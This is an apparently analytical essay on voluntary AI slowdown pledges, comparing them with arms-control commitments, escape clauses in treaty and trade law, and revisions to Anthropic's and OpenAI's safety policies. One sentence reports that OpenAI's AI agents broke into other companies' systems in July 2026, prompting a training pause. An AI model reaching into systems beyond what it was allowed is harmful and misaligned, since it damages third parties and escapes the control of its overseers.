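The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's statement that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that they cite "Pacing the Frontier" as an early sign of coordination. Even a statement that binds none of its signers can therefore create legal trouble for their employers. The suit may fail, since agreeing in public that slower progress would be wise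 is not obviously the same as agreeing to slow down. But companies may avoid firmer promises anyway, because losing such a case means paying three times the damages.

An antitrust exemption would solve the problem, but the companies have had little success getting one. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to add one to a defence bill. Another senator, Josh Hawley, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That suspicion is reasonable, because the largest companies could use a pause to protect their lead. Any exemption would need to cover only specific safety measures and let outsiders see what the companies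 had agreed.

Some lawyers think companies can already do more together than this debate suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller argues that existing law offers several routes for joint safety work. Companies can ask federal agencies for an opinion before they act, but an article in Just Security points out that the answer often takes months.

US antitrust law exempts much collective action by workers, which may protect employees who pledge to stop work. But the exemption mainly covers disputes over pay and working conditions, and a court might not extend it to a walkout meant to slow an entire industry, especially if executives took part.

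### The case for promising first

An unconditional promise avoids most of these difficulties. It needs no quota or secure website, and a company that slows down on its own has made no agreement with a competitor. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit accept that each company may slow down on its own. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements would look like a bid to control regulation.

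If others are waiting for an example, someone also has to go first. In Granovetter's crowd, no one acts unless someone has a threshold of 0. In 1991 the United States announced nuclear cuts before the Soviet Union had promised any, and the Soviet Union answered with its own. Among AI companies, three rivals quickly replied to Amodei's essay, but they were endorsing an idea, which is much easier than matching a cut.

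Going first makes less sense when the promise is to stop. In its June essay, Anthropic again argued against pausing alone. After the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt to training in 2023, no laboratory paused, which Felstead attributes to each company's doubt that the others would follow. Short pauses may be more practical. Altman said that OpenAI paused its model training after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026. OpenAI was responding to an emergency rather than keeping a promise, but the pause shows that a leading company can stop for a time without waiting for its rivals.

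Companies can more easily set an example with promises that reduce their lead only slightly, such as admitting outside evaluators. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) pairs proposed principles for AI legislation with voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. Rivals can copy such steps without negotiating, and legislators can see whether they work.

An individual researcher who goes first gives rivals almost no advantage, so the main argument against pausing alone hardly applies. But the researcher makes the full personal sacrifice and may inspire nobody. Researchers can limit that risk by combining an unconditional promise with a conditional one. For example, a researcher could pledge to spend one day a week on safety research from now on, and to stop capability work for three months once 100 colleagues at each of three companies agree to do the same.

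## Arms-control promises without a treaty

A government that gives up a weapon before its rivals do takes the same kind of risk as an AI company that pauses alone. Governments have done this since the 1950s through non-binding political commitments. Their rivals watched them with seismometers, satellites and spies, so historians know far more about whether these promises held than about whether the 1985 missile-defence pledge did.

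### Speed and durability

Arms treaties take a long time to negotiate and bring into force. American and Soviet negotiators began talks on the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1982 and finished in 1991, and the treaty took effect in 1994. A US president also needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but can make a political commitment in a television broadcast. Political commitments also let each side promise something different, which suits countries with different arsenals, and nobody has to pay for inspections.

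Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, describe the choice between an informal promise and a treaty as a trade-off between speed and durability. They give two examples of presidents who preferred speed. In 2001 George W. Bush offered to cut the US nuclear arsenal by two-thirds without a formal agreement. Vladimir Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and the two presidents compromised on a very short one. In 2013 Barack Obama proposed that the two countries lower their warhead limit by about a third through a joint declaration, because he expected the Senate to resist an amendment to the existing treaty. Russia refused to discuss lower limits unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

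*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the drawbacks of making arms-control promises without a treaty. Rivals may not respond, or may dismiss the promise as propaganda. There are usually no agreed inspections. Governments can also reverse these promises as quickly as they make them, and a reversal may be more dangerous than never having made the promise.

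### The test halts of 1958 and 1985

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only nuclear powers, stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. Each government announced its own halt, and they had no agreement on inspections. Their instruments could detect large explosions in the atmosphere but might have missed small ones underground.

The promises soon became looser. At the end of 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

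The halt lasted 34 months. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It set off more than 50 bombs in just over two months, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. A series that big takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have started preparing while the halt was still in force. Soviet leaders could argue that the French tests had released them, since France was a Western power. Many American officials felt cheated. According to a memoir that Bidgood and Revill cite, some of Ronald Reagan's advisers were still determined in 1985 "never to be taken in again".

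That year Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, tried again. On 28 July he wrote to Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop testing from 6 August until 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He announced the halt publicly the next day. The United States conducted more than 20 tests over the next 19 months, but Gorbachev repeatedly renewed the Soviet halt. Late in 1986 the Soviet government said it would resume after the first American test of the new year. That test came in February 1987, and Gorbachev then ended the halt without having broken its terms.

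Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would stop the Americans from catching up. The United States was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet programme had slowed. American officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative. The suspicion had some basis, since a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit explained how limits on testing could restrict American space weapons.

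Reagan offered instead to let Soviet experts measure a test in Nevada, which the Soviet news agency TASS called a distraction. But talks on testing revived. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and each side measured a test on the other's territory in 1988. In 1990, two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of tests finally took effect. Scholars cited by Bidgood and Revill think Gorbachev's persistence helped by reducing Western suspicion. It is hard to know how much it helped, because relations were improving for other reasons.

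### The nuclear cuts of 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup failed within days, but it raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Many were short-range tactical weapons meant for the battlefield, and some were in republics that were about to leave the union. Sokov and Potter report that an opposition movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some.

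About five weeks later, on 27 September, President George H.W. Bush announced the first of what became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The United States would scrap all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove the rest from surface ships and attack submarines. It would also take its long-range bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. Bush said he would do this whether or not the Soviet Union responded.

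Gorbachev replied on 5 October, eight days after Bush's announcement. He promised to scrap nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, to take tactical weapons off ships, and to stop testing for a year. Some Soviet officials doubted that Bush was sincere, but the Soviet Union was running out of money, and one of its defence officials estimated that the cuts would save 11 billion roubles. Boris Yeltsin renewed the promises for Russia in January 1992 and added to them.

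The promises included no inspections or exchange of data. They specified the share of weapons each country would cut but not the starting totals, so outsiders couldn't work out how many should remain. From 1997 Russia and the NATO countries told each other what percentages they had eliminated, but stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999.

The two countries also disagreed about the weapons that both had promised to put in "central storage". The Americans took this to mean places far from the ships and aircraft that could use them, while the Russians took it to mean any store run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, including those at naval bases. In 2007 the general in charge of that department said that Russia could put the weapons back on ships "if necessary".

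American officials have complained since at least 2004 that Russia had not done everything it promised. That year a Russian delegation said the country had cut its tactical weapons by 75% and had almost finished. Six months later Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives, and a spokesman called them a gesture of goodwill. Sokov and Potter think Russia nevertheless completed the cuts two or three years later. In 2018 the Russian foreign ministry said the initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today". Official statements about the promise therefore changed much more than the number of weapons did.

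The Soviet Union had almost 22,000 tactical weapons in 1991, according to an unofficial estimate, and Russia had about 5,000 by the early 2000s. Together, the United States and Russia removed at least 25,000. Sokov and Potter call the initiatives a success because no treaty has cut nuclear weapons as deeply. The Russian figures remain estimates, however, because there was no official starting total and there were no inspections. In his reply, Gorbachev had proposed a binding treaty with inspections, but the United States was not ready to negotiate, and the Soviet Union dissolved within three months.

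### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence. The promise has held for 57 years with one known lapse. The announcement did not mention toxins, poisons that living things produce, so Nixon added them three months later. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order, which suggests that even a sincere leader may not know what everyone in a large organisation is doing.

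Nixon's advisers had told him he was giving up little. His science advisers found biological weapons slow, unreliable and unpredictable, and the National Security Council thought they were of little use for retaliation because the United States had nuclear weapons. The country kept its chemical weapons, which the military valued more. Critics of the war in Vietnam were also attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides there, so the announcement was good publicity.

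The United States began publicly destroying its stocks in 1971 and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted weapons laboratory. The minister came, but a senior Russian scholar later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances, whatever proof the United States offered.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The United States, by contrast, has largely kept a promise to give up biological weapons that it made three years before signing the treaty. Although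 the convention was binding, it had no inspections, so in that respect it was no stronger than a political commitment.

### The test moratoria since the 1990s

Gorbachev's 1991 test halt prompted members of Congress to propose an American halt, which became law in October 1992. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since. Britain made its last test in 1991 and China in 1996. France stopped in 1992, resumed in 1995 for six more tests, and then stopped for good. India and Pakistan have kept to moratoria since their 1998 tests, through several crises. Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century.

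The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty could make these promises binding, but it is still not in force after 30 years. It has 179 ratifications, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). It can't take effect until nine specific countries ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's global sensor network is already operating, however, and can detect all but very small explosions.

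In late 2025 President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of secretly testing nuclear weapons and ordered American testing "on an equal basis". The order went to the Department of War, which doesn't test nuclear weapons. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) describes the confusion over whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. Russia threatened to resume testing too. Both countries deny having tested, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

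The most specific accusation is that China set off a very small explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) explains that the seismic data are inconclusive. Inspectors could visit the site at short notice only if the treaty were in force. A country can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make such tests easier to detect.

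In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia was still keeping its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests (Moskva 24, *МИД заявил, что Россия продолжает соблюдать добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания*, 2026). As of 9 October, no state was openly violating the test ban. The moratoria have outlasted all the governments that first declared them, but their future now depends partly on a suspicion that nobody can confirm or rule out.

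### Satellites and missiles

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and scattered more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. The following April the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of such missiles, and more than 30 other governments have since made the same promise. A breach would be easy to detect, because radars around the world track debris in orbit. No government that made the promise is known to have broken it.

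Most of the countries that made the promise gave up nothing, since only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed a satellite this way. Of these, only the United States has joined, and it last destroyed a satellite this way in 2008. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao suggests that Russia and China objected partly because the idea came from Washington, and that a country outside the rivalry should have led. Sarah Erickson notes in the same annex that 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed the promise. Satellite operators have a commercial reason to oppose debris, so they may keep defending the promise after the government that made it leaves office.

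Russia has made two recent promises about missiles. The first followed the 2019 collapse of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Putin said Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States had left the treaty because it believed Russia had already deployed a banned missile, so it gave the promise little weight. In 2020 Russia offered mutual inspections, but the two sides never agreed on any, and in August 2025 Russia withdrew the promise. Dmitry Stefanovich, also writing in the annex, thinks the promise slowed the arms race in Europe for a time, though he acknowledges the argument that Russia may have lacked the factories to build more missiles.

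The other promise concerned New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and expired in February 2026. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, recalls that in September 2025 Putin offered to stay within the treaty's limits for one more year, only if the United States did the same. The United States never formally accepted. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In March 2026, Stefanovich thought both countries were still informally keeping to the limits, more or less.

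Relations soon got worse. By July a Russian diplomat was accusing the United States of preparing to load more warheads onto its existing missiles. In November a Russian-led military alliance regretted that Putin's proposal had failed, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). Trump wants a new deal that includes China, which has little reason to accept limits. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian ones at more than 5,000 each. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable.

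On 5 December the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he didn't think "it" would be useful. Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026) read "it" as reviving the old agreements, while Govorit Moskva's *Лавров усомнился в пользе двусторонних переговоров РФ и США по ядерной тематике* read it as new talks with the United States. Either way, the prospects for an agreement look poor. Putin's condition was never clearly met, so Russia would not be breaking its word if it exceeded the limits. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that either country has exceeded them, but inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023.

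### What helped these promises succeed

Bidgood and Revill compared the promises of 1969, 1985 and 1991. They suggest that rivals are more likely to respond when weapons programmes on both sides have levelled off and when the first step requires a sacrifice and is hard to reverse. They also advise governments to tell rivals privately before announcing a promise, say exactly what it covers, and fulfil it where others can see. They warn that three cases, all of them American or Soviet, can support only general hypotheses.

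The contrast between 1985 and 1991 fits most of this advice. In 1985 the United States was in the middle of a weapons build-up, and Gorbachev offered a halt to nuclear testing that he could end with a single test. By 1991 both build-ups were largely over, and Bush offered to destroy weapons. But the Cold War was also ending, Bush and Gorbachev knew each other well, and the two countries had just cooperated against Iraq. Bidgood and Revill say they can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

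Private notice looks like the weakest of the five. Reagan heard about the Soviet test halt a day before the public did, and Gorbachev heard about the American cuts only hours before Bush's broadcast. They heard in different ways. A US diplomat briefed Gorbachev in person, and then Bush telephoned him to discuss the plan. That was easier in 1991, when Bush and Gorbachev already trusted each other.

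The study also mainly measures whether rivals responded or later signed an agreement, rather than whether a promise lasted. Gorbachev halted nuclear tests for 19 months even though the United States kept testing. The moratoria since the 1990s have lasted more than three decades, although they are easy to reverse. First steps that require sacrifice may do more to persuade a rival than to make a promise last.

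### Promises about unwanted weapons

Perhaps these promises lasted only while governments had no use for the weapons, which would make their depth close to zero. Much of the evidence fits. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships in 1991, and Bush's national security adviser called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". Sokov and Potter report that the military chiefs had proposed eliminating all of the navy's tactical nuclear weapons, but civilian officials insisted on keeping some in storage. Nixon's advisers saw little use for biological weapons. The Soviet Union in 1961 and France in 1995 resumed nuclear testing when they wanted to.

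A fair test of this explanation needs cases in which a government wanted the weapon but held back, and India may be one. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who helped run India's 1998 nuclear tests, said publicly that its hydrogen bomb had failed and India needed to test again. Other officials disputed this, and India has not tested one since. A new test would have put its nuclear trade with the United States at risk, so this penalty (L) may have restrained it.

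The American moratorium doesn't fit neatly either. The United States has conducted more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests, and Losey (2025) quotes experts who said that resuming would let other countries test and catch up. An American president might therefore want new test data but want even more to keep China from getting its own. In the keep condition, this restraint comes from a high V, the value of other countries' restraint, rather than a low G. It would weaken if the president became convinced that China was already testing in secret, which is why the Lop Nur accusation matters so much.

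Promising to give up a weapon can also make a government want it less. Once a country has destroyed its germ stocks and its specialists have found other work, restarting the programme is slow and expensive. The theory that governments give up weapons they don't want is good at predicting which promises they will make, but less good at predicting which they will keep.

### Treaties also end

A treaty is not always the more durable choice.

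| Commitment | Form | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| US renunciation of biological weapons | Promise | 1969– | 57 years so far |
| US nuclear test moratorium | Promise | 1992– | 34 years so far |
| INF Treaty | Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 years |
| New START | Treaty | 2011–2026 | 15 years |
| Russian promise on INF-range missiles | Promise | 2019–2025 | 6 years |
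| Three-power test halt | Promise | 1958–1961 | 3 years |
| Gorbachev's test halt | Promise | 1985–1987 | 19 months |

These well-known cases are not a fair sample, and treaties tend to cover weapons that governments care about more. New START expired, and the United States left the other two treaties legally by giving six months' notice. Treaty law also lets a state withdraw, in rare cases, when circumstances change fundamentally.

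The main advantage of a treaty over a voluntary promise may be that it provides better information, not that it lasts longer. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. Nobody can give a comparable figure for the tactical nuclear weapons that Russia scrapped after 1991. The treaty also required six months' notice of withdrawal, which gives a rival time to prepare, whereas the Soviet Union gave hardly any warning before ending its voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing in 1961.

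### Researchers compared with states

Researchers can copy some of what governments did. A biologist who promises not to make viruses more transmissible could destroy the relevant samples and invite critics to visit the laboratory, as the United States did with its germ-weapons facilities. An AI company that promises to stop a line of work could move the team to other projects and let an outside evaluator confirm the move. Its chief executive, like Nixon, would also have to check that nobody had kept anything they were supposed to give up.

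Putin's conditional offer on New START did not specify how the United States should accept or what Russia would do if no answer came, so ten months after the treaty expired, nobody is sure whether the limits still apply. A company that offers to pause if its rivals do could reduce this kind of uncertainty by naming the rivals, setting a date for their replies and announcing on that date whether it will pause.

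Governments can enforce promises in ways that researchers can't. They can often detect a breach without the other side's help, and they can respond by testing or deploying weapons of their own.

AI companies can retaliate too, by speeding up, but they can't watch one another as closely as nuclear powers do. Satellite photos can show a data centre under construction, but not whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

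## Changed circumstances and escape clauses

An AI company that can't see what its rivals are doing may come to believe that they are racing ahead and its own promise of restraint no longer makes sense. The company may be right, or it may be looking for an excuse to break the promise. International lawyers face the same problem when a government argues that circumstances have changed too much for it to keep a treaty.

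The main rule on changed circumstances in treaty law is Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). A state can leave a treaty for this reason only if the change is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state can't rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty.

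Courts rarely accept a plea of changed circumstances. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and later declared the treaty over, arguing that communism had collapsed, the project no longer made economic sense, and scientists knew more about the environmental damage. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected these arguments. It held that the political system of the 1970s was not an essential basis of an agreement about dams, and that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, since the treaty had provisions for adapting to it.

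### Exits with a price

Drafters can also write an escape clause that specifies when a signatory may stop. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argued that such a clause can make an agreement last longer, provided that using it is costly. Governments that sign a trade agreement don't know when a surge of imports will make it politically painful. Without an escape clause, a government may break the agreement when that happens, or refuse to sign it at all. If it can pay to suspend its obligations temporarily, it can return to the agreement later.

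The penalty for using an escape clause has to be neither too low nor too high. As an invented example, suppose that one year in ten is bad, and that breaking a promise gains a signatory 2 units in an ordinary year and 10 in a bad one. The signatory also loses 6 units for the breach, and the agreement ends.

| Price of the exit | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| No exit | Keeps the promise | Breaks it, and the agreement ends |
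| 1 | Uses the exit | Uses the exit |
| 4 | Keeps the promise | Pays, and returns the next year |
| 7 | Keeps the promise | Breaks it, and the agreement ends |

Without an escape clause, the agreement has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. With an escape clause that carries a penalty of 4, it can last indefinitely, although the signatory does not comply in about one year out of ten.

Under world trade rules, a country that raises tariffs to protect an injured industry is supposed to compensate its trading partners, who may otherwise raise tariffs in return. No one enforces a similar penalty when a company suspends a voluntary pledge. The company usually decides for itself whether the escape clause applies, and the penalty is mainly harm to its reputation, which is slight if few people notice. Rosendorff and Milner's argument also works best for temporary pressure. A company whose rivals stay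 reckless for years would face the penalty every year, and might soon prefer to abandon the pledge permanently.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the RSP as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models. For example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready before a model became able to help people make biological weapons, and would pause if it didn't.

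The company described the early sets of safeguards in detail and left the later ones largely undefined. It introduced the third set, ASL-3, in May 2025, with software that blocks dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons.

The policy always had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader, and Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate, which was a small burden for a company that already favoured some regulation.

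On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time those studies finished.

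Anthropic had also expected its findings to help persuade governments to act, but governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it might be impossible for any company to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged in a report that protecting models from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

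Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds the argument that if a careful developer paused alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research and less careful rivals would set the pace of development. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The old policy would have required defences against theft by state hackers for more capable models, but version 3.0 makes them a recommendation to the industry.

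Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of these goals, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. But a company sets such goals expecting to reach them, so they restrain it much less than a promise to stop.

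An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
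| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, and now begins with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or far behind. It has not promised to delay if the race is close and at least one company is careless, although that is when restraint would be hardest and a promise might matter most.

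Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. It also now requires the company to give unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance, because some of the information is highly sensitive. Fewer employees can therefore check the public reports against the unredacted ones.

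The July version also redefines the threshold for AI doubling the rate of AI progress, which Anthropic had already clarified in April. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling and automated research is a plausible cause. If a measure of progress normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, so the measure would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

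### The threshold and the November slowdown

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based the decision on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. A few days earlier, METR had called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

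The 2025 policy called for security against state hackers at a similar threshold. If Anthropic had kept that policy and lacked that security, it would have had to pause or use its escape clause. So the promise might have been hardest to keep less than nine months after the company withdrew it. The current policy instead commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and reports on all of these.

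Anthropic then slowed down somewhat anyway. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable for 14 days after training it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

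These steps go further than Mowshowitz (2026) expected in October, when he concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not pace itself alone. They are still small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days almost worthless and compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little won't help. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but outsiders can't observe that belief.

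### The case for the revision and the case against it

Williams and Freund at first criticised version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. Keeping the promise would have meant either pausing and falling behind rivals, or relying on the escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added. They think it was better to withdraw the promise openly and explain why.

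Anthropic's argument about rivals is also stronger than it would be for a short pause, because the old promise set no limit on a pause's length. If no company can build the required safeguards alone, a pause might never end, and less careful companies would have time to take the lead. The argument still depends on Anthropic being safer than the companies that would overtake it, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

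The old promise may also have discouraged candour. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to buy expensive safeguards or stop work, so it had a reason to find the evidence unclear. In November, when a declaration had milder consequences, the company made one based on a forecast. That fits this explanation, but securities law gave Anthropic another reason to disclose, because it was about to sell shares to the public.

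The main criticism is that Anthropic could have foreseen the rivalry in 2023, and it did foresee much of the problem. Anthropic writes that it recognised at the time that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would be coordinating by the time those safeguards were needed. It could have made the promise conditional on that coordination. Instead, many people took the promise as binding whatever others did, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them.

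Anthropic also withdrew the promise before having to choose between pausing and breaking its word. It had met the ASL-3 requirements at what it calls a reasonable cost. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act, unlike a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway. Yet they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If they were right, the company gave up less restraint in February than its critics feared, but it had also been promising more than it would deliver.

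### Article 62 as an analogy

Treaty law does not apply to a company's policy, but its conditions help to separate the good excuses from the weak ones.

| Condition | For Anthropic | Against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The change is fundamental | American policy turned towards competitiveness | AI companies were already competing in 2023 |
| Nobody foresaw it | Anthropic had hoped for more from governments | It knew that it might be unable to achieve later safeguards alone |
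| The old circumstances were an essential basis of the promise | Expected government action was part of the company's reasoning | The promise itself did not depend on government action |
| The change transforms what the promise requires | A pause might now last indefinitely | Anthropic can still pause, however much it costs |

A plea of changed circumstances would probably fail, mainly because Anthropic foresaw the difficulty. Like Hungary, it had also signed a text that allowed for change, in this case through the escape clause.

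But Anthropic had no treaty partner, and it had always called the policy a living document. Its revision therefore looks more like a state using a treaty's withdrawal clause, which needs no special excuse. The United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the INF Treaty. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, and it announced version 3.0 on the day that version took effect. A notice period would have given employees, customers and critics time to respond while the old promise was still in force.

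### OpenAI's clause and Google's weapons principle

In April 2025, OpenAI added an escape clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it will first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

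Outsiders can partly check whether the clause has been triggered, since a release is public. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and it faces no penalty beyond the embarrassment of an announcement. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would prevent two companies with this rule from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards. Both could still lower their safeguards to just above the level of a third company that has no such rule.

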